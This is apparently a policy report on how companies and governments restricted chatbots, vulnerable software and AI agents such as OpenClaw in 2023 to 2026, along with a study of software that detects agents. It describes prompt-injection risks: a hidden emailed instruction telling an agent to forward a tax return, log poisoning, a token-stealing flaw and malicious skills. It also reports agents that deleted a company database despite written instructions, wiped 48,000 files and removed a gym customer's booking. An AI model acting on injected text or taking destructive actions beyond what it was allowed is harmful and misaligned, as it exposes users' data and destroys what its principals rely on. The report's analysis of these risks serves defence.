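| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data leak | 10 | Immediate | Everyone in Italy | 29 days | OpenAI's new notices and user controls |
| Chatbots, Samsung's DX division, 2023 | Staff entered source code | About 30 | On notice | Work devices, plus company data anywhere | Just over three years | Approved chatbots, including enterprise editions |
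| Ivanti gateways, US agencies, 2024 | Flaws under attack | 9 to the first order, 21 to disconnection | 3 days, then 2 | Two products at civilian agencies | Ended device by device from February 2024 | Rebuilt devices and new passwords |
| Copilot, US House, 2024 | Risk review, no incident | No single start date | Same day | House Windows devices | Almost 18 months | An edition with more data protection |
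| WhatsApp, US House, 2025 | Risk review, no incident | No single start date | About a week | House devices | No known reversal after 17 months | Nothing known |
| OpenClaw, China, 2026 | Official security warnings | Not public | Not public | Some state banks and agencies | Not public | Nothing known |
| DeepSeek, US agencies, 2026 | Doubt about Chinese control | No single start date | Immediate | Civilian agencies, including other firms' products | In force after four months | Nothing |

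### Whether quick orders are short ones

In the table, quick orders seem to be narrow and short, while slow ones become laws and last. Zoom and Ivanti fit the first pattern well. In both cases the institution acted within about three weeks of the trigger, covered only its own schools or agencies, and let at least some users back within about five weeks. Kaspersky fits the second, since the US government took most of 2017 to remove it and Congress then banned it by name, with no end date.

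Several rows in the table do not fit the pattern. Italy's order was quick and short but covered a whole country. Samsung acted about a month after its leak and kept its ban for three years. The House blocked Copilot on the day it told staff, without any law, and the block lasted almost eighteen months. The DeepSeek order came slowly, but it isn't a statute, and a later secretary of homeland security may be able to withdraw it. TikTok's return to federal devices showed that even a law can stop applying to a product.

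How long a ban lasts probably depends more on what triggered it than on how fast it was imposed. A flaw or a leak usually has a specific date and a fix, while doubt about a vendor's government has neither. Speed and duration would then be correlated without either causing the other.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not begin with a security scare, but it helps test whether quick restrictions are also short. Two federal agencies cut off Claude on the day of President Trump's order, making this one of the quickest restrictions. The Pentagon's exclusion still had no end date in December. The case suggests that duration depends more on what officials object to than on how fast they act.

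The evidence on slow orders is also limited. The DeepSeek order has lasted only about as long as New York City's ChatGPT ban did before the city lifted it. An order with no end date may last for decades, or a new administration may drop it next year. The Kaspersky ban is the only evidence that a ban over foreign control can last for many years.

The time between an order and its deadline seems to depend on who owns the computers and whether the vendor can respond first. The House could block Copilot the same day because it needed nobody's permission, but the Department of Homeland Security gave Kaspersky about two months to reply before removal began.

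### Whether written conditions shorten a ban

Setting conditions for lifting a ban should shorten it, because the vendor then has a defined task to complete. Italy's data protection authority gave OpenAI a list of required changes and a deadline, and ChatGPT was back 17 days after the list came out. CISA gave agencies exact steps for rebuilding Ivanti devices, and some agencies had reconnected theirs by 9 February, a week after the deadline for disconnecting them.

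Samsung's ban also had a written condition, but it lasted longer than any other ban in the table that has ended. The kind of condition seems to explain the difference. OpenAI could see what Italy wanted and had a strong reason to do it quickly, since it had lost a whole country's users. Samsung's condition depended on its own security measures, so no outside company could speed it up, and with no deadline to meet, its managers were under little pressure to finish.

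Bans without published conditions also sometimes ended quickly. New York dropped its ChatGPT ban in under five months without asking OpenAI for anything, and its Zoom ban, which seems to have had no formal list of demands, lasted about a month. The table therefore only weakly supports the idea that a condition shortens a ban. The table gives somewhat better support to the narrower idea that a specific, dated condition shortens a ban when whoever can meet it loses money while the ban lasts.

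Bans that come with a list of required repairs could end sooner because an institution is more likely to write a list when it already expects the vendor to make the repairs. It would probably have let that software back soon anyway. To test whether the list itself matters, somebody would have to find similar faults in similar products where one institution wrote a list and another did not. The Zoom bans of 2020 come closest, because many institutions reacted to the same faults at once, but those institutions differed too much in how badly they needed video lessons or meetings.

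### Whether an enterprise edition ends a ban

The House let Copilot back in an edition with stronger data protection, Samsung's approved tools included enterprise editions, and New York's schools got a version of Zoom with stricter settings. In these cases, lifting the ban did not bring back the original product. Samsung's decision to allow ChatGPT again does not show that it found the 2023 chatbot safe, because it approved a different product under the same name. The House may still block the consumer version of Copilot that it banned in 2024.

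A more secure edition of a banned tool can be available long before anyone lifts the ban. In March 2024 Microsoft planned to offer AI tools with stronger security to government agencies that summer, and the House waited more than a year after that. Samsung waited almost three years after ChatGPT Enterprise went on sale. An enterprise edition helps managers justify changing their minds, but they usually need another motive to do so. At the House, those motives included price, politics and the example of the executive branch.

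Italy and New York did not follow the pattern of restoring access through a separate edition, since both let ordinary users back onto ChatGPT without one. A separate edition also does little to resolve an objection to the vendor's government. The closest thing DeepSeek has to an enterprise edition is a copy of its model on an American server, and the July 2026 order covers products that run such copies.

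Better data-handling terms are a good response to a leak through a chatbot, but they would have done much less about the Ivanti break-ins, where business customers were already paying for the product.

### The directives CISA retired

Official end dates can also mislead. In January 2026 CISA retired ten emergency directives issued between 2019 and 2024, the most it had ever retired at once. In its announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*, CISA said the orders had reduced urgent risks to civilian agencies as intended.

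CISA closed ten emergency directives because agencies had finished the required work or because BOD 22-01, the standing directive on known exploited flaws, now covered it (Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*). The headline of TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant* focuses on the second reason. CISA replaced BOD 22-01 in June, five months after relying on it to retire the older directives.

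The ten included the SolarWinds order of December 2020 but not the Ivanti directive of 2024. The SolarWinds order formally stayed in effect for five years, but within weeks CISA set conditions for running the Orion program again. Measuring the restriction by the life of the order would give a duration many times too long, so the table counts the time until people could use the software again.

The list also included a 2021 order on Pulse Connect Secure, the earlier name of Ivanti's product. CISA was probably right that agencies had dealt with the flaws behind that order, but the October 2026 attack on a fully patched Ivanti device came only nine months after CISA retired the order.

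### The crises that led to no ban

The table lists only restrictions, so it shows how long bans lasted but not how often a security crisis leads to one. The breaches at Microsoft and SolarWinds were among the most serious of the past decade, and neither led to a lasting ban.

Suppose 200 serious software crises led to ten bans, each within two weeks of the crisis. The next crisis would have only a 5% chance of leading to a ban, but someone who remembered only the bans would expect one within two weeks.

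Data of this kind are scarce, but CISA's catalogue gives some idea of the scale. By 2023 it listed more than 1,000 flaws that attackers had used, while the ten retired emergency directives covered six years. These figures don't give an exact rate, because CISA issued other emergency directives and one directive can cover several flaws. Still, CISA clearly responded to the great majority of exploited flaws by setting a repair deadline, without issuing an emergency order. Most of the ten directives required agencies to patch a product but not to stop using it permanently.

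Memory also distorts how long bans seem to last. Suppose that each year institutions issue twelve month-long bans and one permanent ban. After five years, 60 of the 65 bans will have been short, but a list of those still in force would show five permanent bans and about one short one. Someone reading that list could easily conclude that bans usually last.

Bans are also easier to find in the news than their reversals, because a company's ban makes a better story than the email that ends it. In 2023, reporters listed JPMorgan and Bank of America among the worried companies restricting ChatGPT, but it is much harder to find out what each bank allows now. The lack of any reported reversal of the House's WhatsApp ban is decent evidence that the ban is still in force, since journalists follow the House closely. It would be much weaker evidence for a private company, and weaker still for a Chinese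 state bank that told its staff about OpenClaw in a private notice.

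## How institutions have restricted AI agents so far

OpenClaw seems to have drawn more restrictions than any other AI agent, including warnings from Chinese state banks to their staff. Institutions objected mostly to how much of a user's computer it could access, and many acted before they had lost anything. Other agents have destroyed data, which led to calls for better backups and permissions but no reported bans.

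### How OpenClaw spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the tool in November 2025 as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and finally OpenClaw in late January 2026. Users run this agent framework on their own computers, connect it to a language model and to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and send it instructions by text. It can read and write files, operate the mouse and keyboard, and run scripts, according to the Korean business site BizHankook. Steinberger counted 2 million visitors in a week, though many of them may never have installed it.

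The main security objection to OpenClaw is that it can read private data, takes in text from strangers, and can send information out. This combination, which a researcher quoted in The Star called a "lethal trifecta", is a risk even if the software has no bugs. For example, a stranger could email the user a hidden instruction to forward the user's tax return. The model receives the user's orders and the stranger's email as one stream of text, so it may obey both. The agent could not leak the document this way if it lacked any one of the three abilities, and most restrictions on agents so far remove at least one.

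OpenClaw also had ordinary security flaws. In the most serious early one, CVE-2026-25253, OpenClaw's control page took a server address from a link, connected to that server and sent it the secret token that unlocks the agent. An attacker with the token could run commands on the victim's computer. ThreatCluster's *Korean Tech Firms Ban OpenClaw Due to Security Breach Risks*, a machine-generated timeline, dates the first public attack code to 27 January and the flaw's official listing to 1 February. The developers released a fix at about the same time. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, also lists a way to bypass the login check and "log poisoning", in which an attacker plants text in a log that the agent may later read.

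OpenClaw users can download "skills", packages of instructions and code that let the agent do a new task. In early February the security firm Koi Security checked 2,857 skills in the main public catalogue and found that 341 of them, about 12%, were malicious. Many of these told users to first install another program, which stole passwords.

### The first company bans

Some companies acted before the flaw was public. Jason Grad, who runs a startup called Massive, told his 20 employees to keep OpenClaw "off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. The news site Attack of the Fanboy dates his message to 26 January, before any employee had installed OpenClaw, and says his policy is to "mitigate first, investigate second".

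An employee of Valere, a software company whose clients include Johns Hopkins University, mentioned OpenClaw to colleagues a few days later, and the company's president banned it at once. About a week after that, Valere let its research team try OpenClaw on an old computer, with 60 days to work out whether it could be safe for business, Wired reported. Massive tested OpenClaw on isolated cloud machines and within weeks released a product for its users. Both firms kept the tool away from their own data while they studied it. This is closer to a conditional restriction than a ban, though neither firm waited for a vendor to fix anything.

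A Meta executive warned his staff that anyone who put OpenClaw on a normal work laptop could be fired, according to Slashdot. The OECD's summary described this as a ban by Meta, but one executive's warning to his staff does not show that Meta had a company-wide rule.

The South Korean restrictions covered many more people. On 9 February, Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026) reported that Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, which runs the Karrot marketplace app, had told employees, including developers, not to use OpenClaw within the company. Kakao banned it on its corporate network and work devices and said this was to protect "information assets", according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*. Asia Business Daily called these the broadest restrictions Korean IT companies had placed on an AI service since they restricted DeepSeek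 the year before.

Kakao's stated reason for its ban applies even to a fully patched agent, because an agent with access to an employee's files can still send them outside the company. ThreatCluster links the Korean bans to CVE-2026-25253, and the timing fits, since the companies acted 12 days after the attack code appeared. But the fix was already out by then, and Kakao could have told staff to update instead.

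These companies did not reject agents altogether. Naver has deployed Claude Code, a coding agent that also reads files and runs commands, across its whole engineering organisation, according to Anthropic, which sells it. Kakao kept OpenClaw away from its own files, but the Korean news site Digital Today reports that the company lets outside users connect the agent to its developer platform, which offers Kakao's calendar, map and messaging services. The companies seem to have objected to agents that employees set up themselves, without a vendor contract or the IT department's involvement.

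### The Chinese notices

In early February, China's industry ministry warned through its national vulnerability database that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose systems to attacks and data leaks. The ministry advised organisations to check whether their copies were reachable from the internet and to use strong authentication, but it did not ban the tool.

Use of OpenClaw then grew quickly. In early March nearly a thousand people reportedly queued outside the Shenzhen headquarters of the internet company Tencent, where engineers were installing OpenClaw for free, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax launched versions of the tool or products compatible with it.

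State bodies began sending private notices around the same time. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (11 March 2026) says the notices had arrived "in recent days", about five weeks after the ministry's warning. They covered office computers and some personal phones, and some notices required only prior approval. Several organisations also told anyone who had already installed OpenClaw to tell their superiors, who would arrange a security check and possibly remove the software.

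Relying on staff to report their own installations is a weak way to build an inventory. Those who fear punishment may delete the program without telling anyone, and then nobody checks whether an attacker got in while it was running. No Chinese institution has published how many copies it found.

Meanwhile, local governments were proposing to pay people to build on OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district drafted a plan to pay developers of OpenClaw apps as much as 2 million yuan (about $289,000) and sought public comment on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi proposed free housing, rent-free offices and as much as $720,000 for startups, The Online Citizen reported.

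These policies contradict each other less than they seem to. A state bank holds millions of customers' records and gains little if one clerk automates an inbox, while a district that subsidises a startup hopes for jobs and tax revenue and bears little of the risk. The notices fit poorly with the view that bans depend on a product's country of origin. In January, Beijing ordered companies to replace American and Israeli security software with Chinese products. No report of the OpenClaw notices mentions an order to switch to Chinese versions, although several were on sale.

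### Guidelines, removals and whether use fell

The vulnerability database published security guidelines the same week the notices became public. It had written them with agent providers and security firms for people who would keep using OpenClaw. It advised users to run only the latest official version, give the agent as few permissions as possible, limit its exposure to the internet and guard against browser hijacking. It also advised them not to run the agent from an administrator account, install skills that ask for passwords or turn off its activity logs. The database warned that linking a messaging app could give the agent too much power to read, change and delete files. Most people use OpenClaw through such a link, so anyone who followed this advice strictly would lose much of its convenience.

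The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, planned to start testing standards for trustworthy agents in late March. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technology with "extraordinary speed" but that people were adopting agents even faster.

At the same time, sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, began offering to uninstall OpenClaw for about 299 yuan ($44), though some charged up to $87. Some promised to remove leftover files and possible viruses, and others offered home visits for a higher price. One user joked that installing the tool cost 599 yuan and removing it cost another 299.

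The listings show that sellers expected customers, but they don't show that many people paid. They also suggest that some users could not remove the program themselves, so an order to uninstall it may need help from IT staff to work. But many of these customers would have been private individuals not covered by any notice, and the price they paid does not indicate how many state employees obeyed.

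Nobody seems to have measured whether use fell after the restrictions in China or Korea. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* says that use kept growing despite the warnings, but gives no figures. Even if total use grew, use inside Kakao and Naver could have fallen to almost nothing. The best available evidence on workplaces comes from OpenClaw's own makers.

### OpenClaw Enterprise

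Lin (2026) announced an edition of OpenClaw for organisations in *OpenClaw Enterprise* on 29 September, almost eight months after the Korean bans. He wrote that organisations had made little use of long-running agents and that "the default stance of IT in most organizations" was to ban platforms like OpenClaw. He gave no survey or count. He had a reason to stress these bans because he was launching a safer edition, but he was also admitting that most IT departments shut out his project's main product, which developers seldom do. IT departments probably do tend to ban such platforms, though "most" could mean anything from a slim majority to nearly all.

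The enterprise edition separates one group's agents from another's, runs them in sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can access), and uses a language model to review what they do. Administrators can set detailed permissions, audit an agent's history, and replace the model, the sandbox or the framework. OpenAI started the project and donated it to the independent OpenClaw Foundation, which develops it with the software company Red Hat and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

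Samsung and the US House allowed chatbots again after enterprise editions became available, but customers have to do more themselves with OpenClaw Enterprise. An organisation that buys ChatGPT Enterprise gets a contract with a vendor that runs the service. OpenClaw Enterprise is free and runs on the customer's own machines, so data need not pass to the maker, but the customer's staff have to configure the sandboxes and permissions correctly. The software had not reached version 1.0 when it was announced, and the Foundation recommended it only for internal pilots. Red Hat and OpenAI were running such pilots, but neither is a typical customer, because both helped to build the software and OpenAI was already giving OpenClaw agents full access to some of its code.

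### Agents that destroyed data

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the customer database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. During a routine task, the agent found a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports a 30-hour outage during which rental firms could not see customer records or recent bookings. PocketOS got its data back two days later.

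The agent had written instructions not to take destructive or irreversible steps without permission. A model can fail to follow such an instruction, but a login without the right to delete a database would still block the deletion. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, similarly blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards, and said this was not a story about "one bad agent". Railway, the hosting company, reportedly changed its system afterwards so that deletions like this one no longer take effect immediately.

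The second case came to light in September. A developer had asked an agent to repair software for analysing old stock-options data. While rebuilding a test environment, the agent came across Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's Git database, so the developer could not restore earlier versions of the files from it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that programmers on Reddit mostly criticised the developer for keeping no remote backup.

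No report of either case mentions anyone banning the agent. This is weak evidence that the victims didn't ban it, because a small firm or a lone developer might drop a tool quietly. It is better evidence that governments and large companies didn't, because reporters usually notice their bans.

Backups explain much of the difference. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 500 chance of wiping a company's data in a year. If the loss would cost $1 million, the expected cost is $2,000 a year. With a remote backup, the same accident might cost $20,000 in lost time, and the expected cost falls to $40 a year. Banning the agent would then save only $40 a year, probably much less than the agent is worth. But a backup cannot undo a leak. Kakao and the Chinese banks were worried about leaks, so they had more reason to ban the tool than PocketOS did.

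Agents have caused accidental harm in more cases than these two deletions. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software that controls agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such harm. The count also can't show how often agents fail without the number of tasks they completed safely. No institution that restricted agents is known to have cited an accidental deletion as its reason.

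### Goldman Sachs and limits by role

Goldman Sachs, the US investment bank, took coding agents away from most of its staff in October 2026 without citing any incident. Its updated guidance reserved Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools for engineers. Bloomberg reported the change on 2 November, and State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) adds that it followed a review of productivity and risk. "Strats", who work between trading, quantitative research and programming, kept their access. Engineers make up just over 12,000 of the bank's roughly 47,000 employees, or little more than a quarter.

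Goldman Sachs had been praising the practice before it stopped it. In July its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said that traders and bankers had built tools with AI and passed them to engineers to improve. Traders had used the agents to track clients' trading and to model market moves.

The argument for limiting agents by role is that their risk depends on who uses them and with what safeguards. Claude Code usually has the same access as the person running it. Code that an engineer produces with it normally goes through review and testing before it touches anything important. A trader can run a script immediately, on a machine that also handles client information, and may not read code well enough to spot a mistake. The same agent is therefore riskier on a trading desk. A bank-wide rule would either leave that risk in place or take a useful tool from thousands of engineers.

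Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, writes that the restriction has also left the traders with no in-house replacement for now and made their work slower again. State of AI notes that Goldman's own AI assistant remains open to everyone, but an assistant that answers questions cannot replace a tool that writes and runs programs. Britain's NCSC lists slow access to software as one cause of hidden use, and traders who want a small tool now have to wait for an engineer. Cornelißen thinks the bank's explanation is thin and that clearer rules and better training would have dealt with the problem. Training might help traders check their scripts, but it would not give them a review process like the engineers'.

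Banks have also restricted AI by location. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* (2026) says that Goldman's Hong Kong staff lost access to Claude models in the spring after the bank interpreted its contract with Anthropic strictly. Anthropic said it had never officially supported Claude there. JPMorgan removed Claude from its Hong Kong list in June. ChatGPT and Gemini stayed available at Goldman's office, so the restriction was about one vendor's terms and had little to do with the risks of agents. It still stopped staff there from using any agent that runs on Claude.

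### Governments and parliaments

The US Senate restricts AI agents based on what they can access. In March 2026 its Sergeant at Arms, whose office runs the Senate's computers, approved ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot Chat for official work in a memo that 404 Media published. Agents such as Claude Code remained off limits or under evaluation. Under the rules, approved platforms "cannot independently access internal Senate drives", shared folders, email or Teams chats (Chen, 2026, *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*).

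A rule like this needs no list of banned products, so the Senate does not have to update it each time a new agent appears. It may still need updating because vendors keep adding agent features to chatbots, and an approved product could break the rule after an update. The House made the opposite choice in 2025 when it brought back an edition of Copilot that could connect to staff email and stored files.

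The limit bothers some people in Washington. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Senate offices could not use any of the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI rules. The Senate may loosen the limit soon, because officials told the Senate Appropriations Committee that they would review agentic AI in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. They also planned to evaluate models that run on site, which would let offices use AI without sending data to a cloud service.

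Singapore has so far only given advice. In *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, Lee (2026) reported in November that the authorities had told users of personal agents to connect only the apps they need, keep the agent away from sensitive accounts, and make it ask before it deletes or shares a file. The advice came as agents such as Meta's Muse were reaching ordinary consumers, whom an employer's ban cannot protect. The last instruction is a weak safeguard if it is only written down, because a similar written instruction failed to stop PocketOS's agent.

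The US government has also restricted models that agents run on. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a way around their safety limits. Anthropic responded by closing access to both, according to Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt. The order was about dangerous model abilities, but every agent that relied on those models also lost access to them. The DeepSeek order that became public in October similarly applies to an agent only if it runs on DeepSeek's technology.

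### Shops that keep out other people's agents

Website owners, by contrast, have to deal with agents that belong to their visitors. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser whose agent can shop for its user. Amazon complained that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer has the same right to use the account as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold. eBay instead used its user agreement to forbid "buy-for-me agents" that did not have its permission, starting on 20 February 2026.

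Security is only part of Amazon's motive for restricting outside shopping agents. An agent that misreads a page can order the wrong goods, leaving the shop to handle the return. But agents also skip the advertisements and suggestions that earn a shop money, and Amazon has been building shopping agents of its own. Like Google's block on Zoom in 2020, the restriction helps the company that imposed it compete, so it is weaker evidence that outside agents are dangerous.

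### Trigger, scope and duration

The table sorts the cases by what triggered them, whom they covered and their status in early December 2026. It includes the two deletions for comparison.

| Case | Trigger | Scope | Duration or current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw at Massive and Valere, January 2026 | Unvetted tool; no loss | Company devices and accounts | Isolated tests within weeks |
| OpenClaw at Kakao, Naver and Danggeun, February | Fear of leaks, soon after a serious flaw | Company networks and work devices | No known reversal |
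| OpenClaw at Chinese state bodies, March | Official warnings and rapid adoption | Office computers, some personal phones; some notices required only approval | No known reversal |
| Agents at the US Senate, March | Access to internal data; no incident | Official work | Review due in fiscal 2027 |
| Claude at banks in Hong Kong, spring | Vendor's terms | One city | No known reversal |
| Coding agents at Goldman Sachs, October | Internal review; no known incident | Everyone except engineers and strats | In force |
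| Outside agents on eBay, February | Site's control over its marketplace | Agents without permission | No known reversal |
| PocketOS database, April | Agent deleted data | No reported ban | Data recovered in two days |
| 48,000 files, September | Agent deleted data | No reported ban | Calls for remote backups |

Of these bans, only Valere's came with a timetable, which gave the company's own researchers 60 days to complete a study. OpenClaw's developers could fix a flaw, but they could not make the tool safe for a bank's records while the bank gave it unrestricted access to them. Institutions can limit an agent's access themselves, so they do not have to wait for a vendor as the users of Ivanti's gateways did in 2024. But nobody is pressing them to finish doing so, which is how Samsung's "temporary" restriction on chatbots came to last three years.

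## Whether AI agents can be banned like earlier software

An order against Kaspersky's antivirus program could name one company, and an agency that deleted the program removed nearly everything it objected to. A ban on AI agents is harder to define. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes an agent as a language model with outside tools, data sources, memory and planning steps. Different companies may supply these parts, and a user can often replace one and keep the rest. One view is that banning any single part will therefore achieve little. The opposite view is that agents are easier to restrict than older software, because most can do nothing useful without logins that the institution controls.

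### Where a restriction can act

An institution can ban a particular model. If the model's maker cuts off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, every agent that depends on that model stops at once. But an agent that copies invoice amounts from an accounts clerk's inbox into a spreadsheet may work just as well with another company's model, and it will then read the same inbox with much the same risk. Banning a company by name may not remove its models either, because cloud platforms and resellers offer many of them and some models can run on a laptop. A model is harder to remove when it is deeply built into other systems, as the Pentagon's slow move away from Claude showed.

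Blocking the framework, the program that runs the agent on the clerk's computer, is closest to the older bans. It disrupts little work when staff have an approved alternative, but the available tools cover few programs. In an August preview, Microsoft (2026) lists seven agents that administrators can detect on staff computers and one, OpenClaw, that they can block, though only on Windows computers that the employer manages. A few dozen lines of code are also enough to make an agent, and blocking OpenClaw would not affect one that an employee wrote herself. Broader blocks do more damage. Many coding agents run inside ordinary code editors, so blocking the editor would also stop programmers who use no agent.

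A network filter can block traffic to AI services whichever framework an agent uses, but it can't identify the program that opened a connection. A firm that pays for a chatbot and wants to stop an unapproved agent using a model from the same provider therefore has to allow both or block both. Office filters also don't cover laptops that staff use elsewhere or models that run on the computer itself.

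Disconnecting an agent from accounts works wherever the agent runs. Shane Mac, who runs a software company, set up a personal agent to send him reports on his bank accounts. On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in his company's Slack, in a channel with a name similar to that of his private chat with his agents. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, explains that Mac had connected his work Slack to one agent and that all his agents shared the connection. Mac then disconnected everything, including his calendars and payments, which also ended any useful work the agents did with them. An employer can do the same for work accounts, though in most Microsoft 365 setups staff can still connect a new app by clicking "Allow". Disconnecting an agent does not retrieve data it has already copied.

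Narrower permissions let an institution keep an agent connected to its systems while removing the dangerous access. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, and could not undo the removal. If the booking system had let each customer change only their own bookings, the other customer would have kept their place. Permissions don't prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take, such as Mac's agent posting in Slack. They also go out of date. In one Australian Signals Directorate scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts and reviews that access only once. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool the agent uses can approve payments. Keeping permissions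 narrow takes staff time, because someone has to work out what each agent needs and check again when its job changes.

Limits by role, like those at Goldman Sachs, restrict agents to people whose work others review, and staff in the excluded jobs work more slowly. These limits are based on the assumption that each agent acts for one person. The same guidance describes a shared agent that installs updates on company computers and has broad rights to change files. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its own rights allow it to. A rule about who may use agents would prevent this only if the system also checked the rights of the person asking.

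Limits on accounts and permissions have an advantage over other measures because they still apply after the user changes the model, framework or computer. They protect only the institution's own systems, but those are usually what it is worried about.

### Finding agents on office computers

An institution has to find the agents on its computers before it can restrict them. Canale and Soulis tested in November 2026 whether software could find agents on Windows.

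An agent typically keeps a connection to an outside service and runs commands on the computer. Many harmless programs do the same, including the tools programmers use to install software. Any agent could therefore have a lookalike that runs the same script but connects to an ordinary online service instead of a model. A rule based only on behaviour cannot tell the two apart, so it either misses the agent or flags the lookalike. The program Agent Detector also checks which service a program connects to, using a list of 184 entries for AI services, and combines this with evidence from installed software, settings and records of past use.

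The test used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not full agents (such as a script that queries a model but cannot act) and 9 ordinary workloads, including 3 lookalikes. Each ran five times on one laptop. The table counts results that occurred in most runs.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads wrongly flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
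| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three lookalikes and a routine software installation. The list of names matched nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a known product. Agent Detector found ten of the twelve agents in every run and the other two in three of the five runs. It also found all three components.

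The perfect score in the last row overstates how well the detector works. Canale and Soulis had corrected it twice after seeing its mistakes on this test, so it had already been adjusted to some of the cases. They also scanned each agent within about half a minute of starting it, when the evidence was fresh. The test was small, too. At the usual 95% confidence level, a detector that finds only 74% of such agents could have found all twelve here, and one that wrongly flags a third of ordinary workloads could have flagged none of the nine.

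In a separate trial, the detector scanned an agent that connected to its model only part of the time, and detected it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. This is less of a problem if the agent is busy all day, because it can be scanned repeatedly. If each of eight hourly scans had the same independent chance of detecting the agent, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time. Real results would probably be worse, because the detector recognises some AI services less reliably than the one in this trial.

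The detector finds only what is on the computer when it runs, and its list of services needs constant updating. It does not cover agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud or on staff's own devices. Canale and Soulis propose a trial across a real workforce, which would also show how common unapproved agents are.

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice that they must acknowledge, and repeats the notice until the agent is gone. It does not block anything, on the reasoning that most people who run unapproved agents mean well and may not know a policy exists, and that other software can do the blocking once IT staff know what to block.

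### Whether agents multiply unapproved tools

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make hidden software grow exponentially, partly because tools are now so easy to make. Before agents, an employee who wanted an unapproved tool usually had to find one that someone else had made.

They express the argument as an equation. Let X be the number of unapproved tools this month and δ the share that disappears each month, because IT staff remove them or people abandon them. Let φ be the share of tools that are themselves agents (such as a scheduled script that calls a model), σ the number of new tools each of those creates in a month, and N the number that employees' own agents add. Next month's total is

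X × (1 − δ + σφ) + N

If σφ is smaller than δ, the total levels off. If σφ is larger, the total grows exponentially, even if no more employees start using agents.

Their illustrative figures imply that tools which create other tools add 10% to the total each month. If 5% of tools disappear each month, the total grows by at least 5% a month and doubles within about 14 months. If 15% disappear, it levels off at ten tools per employee, still ten times the level without agents.

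The equation produces this growth because it leaves out limits on budgets, attention and the number of useful tasks. More importantly, nobody has measured σ. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developers' computers, which found that about half had at least one connector program that gives agents a tool or a data source. This shows that agents have plenty of ways to act, but not that the things they create go on to create others. The model also counts every tool equally, though a script that renames photos is much less dangerous than one that can open payroll records.

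It also assumes tools disappear at a steady rate. But if an employee's agent has written forty scripts that all use the same login, cancelling that login can stop most of the scripts' work the same afternoon.

### Why agents may be easier to cut off

An agent that reads a company's email needs a login to the email system, and it usually needs a paid account to use a model. The company can cancel a login or access key centrally, which cuts off the agent's access from every machine, including those IT staff never found. By contrast, agencies had to search their computers for Kaspersky's software before they could remove it.

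A company also has less need to find every agent if its systems block unregistered ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, keeping a register of agents, and denying access to any agent not on it. An agent's requests leave records in the systems it uses, so investigators can often reconstruct what it did. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to log agents' actions and keep a way to halt them.

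A ban works best when the agent has a separate identity. If an employee clicks "Allow" to connect an outside assistant to work email, an administrator can see that connection and cancel it. But an agent on the employee's own computer often acts with the employee's own rights. The company may then be unable to lock out the agent without locking out the employee, and its logs may not show which of them deleted a file.

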